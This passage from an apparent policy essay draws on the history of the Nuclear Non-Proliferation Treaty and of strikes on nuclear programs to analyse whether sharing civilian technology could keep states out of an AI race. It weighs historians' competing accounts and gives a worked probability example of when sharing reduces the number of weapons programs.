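AI projects differ from nuclear programs in ways that could raise or lower q. A large data centre is easier to find than a secret enrichment plant, but a model, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied, so the attacker would also have to make sure no copies survive elsewhere. A short delay could matter more in a close AI race than it did to Israel, which was trying to keep its neighbours from getting nuclear weapons at all. Attacking data centres would also disrupt ordinary businesses, which could make retaliation more likely. The nuclear record is therefore weaker evidence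 for any particular value of q or k than for the general finding that strikes often cause shorter delays than attackers hope.

### Civilian technology in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known case of states sharing technology in return for restraint. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they were to get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to work towards disarmament. In the early 1960s President Kennedy had warned of a rapid increase in the number of nuclear states. Today about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

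*The IAEA Solution*, which also contains the knowledge-sharing model, uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as its main historical case. The superpowers' first draft, in 1966, covered only stopping the spread of weapons. Other countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots, and several of them were thought capable of building a bomb within a decade. Revisions beginning in 1967 added the promise to share civilian technology. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of their "Goldilocks" effect because the have-nots were close enough to a bomb to win concessions, but most were far enough away to find civilian technology a worthwhile substitute.

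There is good evidence that the offer of nuclear technology attracted members to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gibbons finds in *Supply to Deny* that most major suppliers began to require buyers to join non-proliferation agreements after India's nuclear test in 1974, and that this persuaded some states to join. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt joined the treaty partly to get nuclear technology from Western suppliers.

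Civilian nuclear help can bring a country closer to a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Stafford and Trager cite several studies in which states that received nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, and eventually to acquire them. One of these studies also finds that joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons program.

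Whether sharing helps overall depends on how many recipients would have stayed out without it. Suppose a state has a 20 per cent chance of starting a weapons program outside the treaty, 10 per cent as a member without assistance, and 15 per cent as a member with assistance. Assistance then reduces the number of weapons programs if more than half of the recipients would have stayed out without it, and increases the number if fewer than half would have. The same test would apply to an AI leader that shared its methods to keep others out of a race.

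Historians disagree about whether the treaty was really a bargain of this kind. Dane Swango argues that when the United States signed, it was not committed to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it shared technology with some states that did not join. Miller (2015) describes two explanations based on the superpowers' own interests. In one, they wanted to stop their clients from becoming independent by building nuclear weapons. In the other, which is Swango's, they mainly wanted to stop West Germany and India from building them. American sharing also began before the treaty, partly for other reasons. According to the Arms Control Association, President Eisenhower abandoned strict nuclear secrecy largely because the Soviet Union would soon be able to offer civilian nuclear help.

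These accounts are better at explaining why the superpowers wanted a treaty than why other countries accepted one. Swango himself notes that both non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies said they could not join such an unequal system without something in return. The promise of technology could therefore have helped persuade them to join, even if Washington did not see it as part of an exchange.

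The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only a partial test of benefit sharing. Its members received civilian technology but no share of the military advantage that nuclear weapons bring, and some agreed to go without nuclear weapons because an ally had promised to protect them. The weapons already existed, so nobody was offering to stay out of a race to build them first. If the follower in an AI race expects the winner to dominate it, access to civilian AI may be worth much less to it than civilian reactors were to states with a nuclear-armed ally.

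Later experience shows that a supplier can weaken its own offer by extending the benefits to countries outside the treaty. An article from the Council of American Ambassadors pointed out that a proposed nuclear agreement between the United States and India would give India, which had never signed the treaty, benefits previously reserved for members. Competition between suppliers has a similar effect. Gibbons (2021) finds little evidence that Russia and China make their customers accept the strictest inspections, and Egypt has arranged help from both for its reactor at El Dabaa while refusing those inspections. An AI leader would also struggle to get restraint in return for access to its models if another country offered comparable models without conditions.
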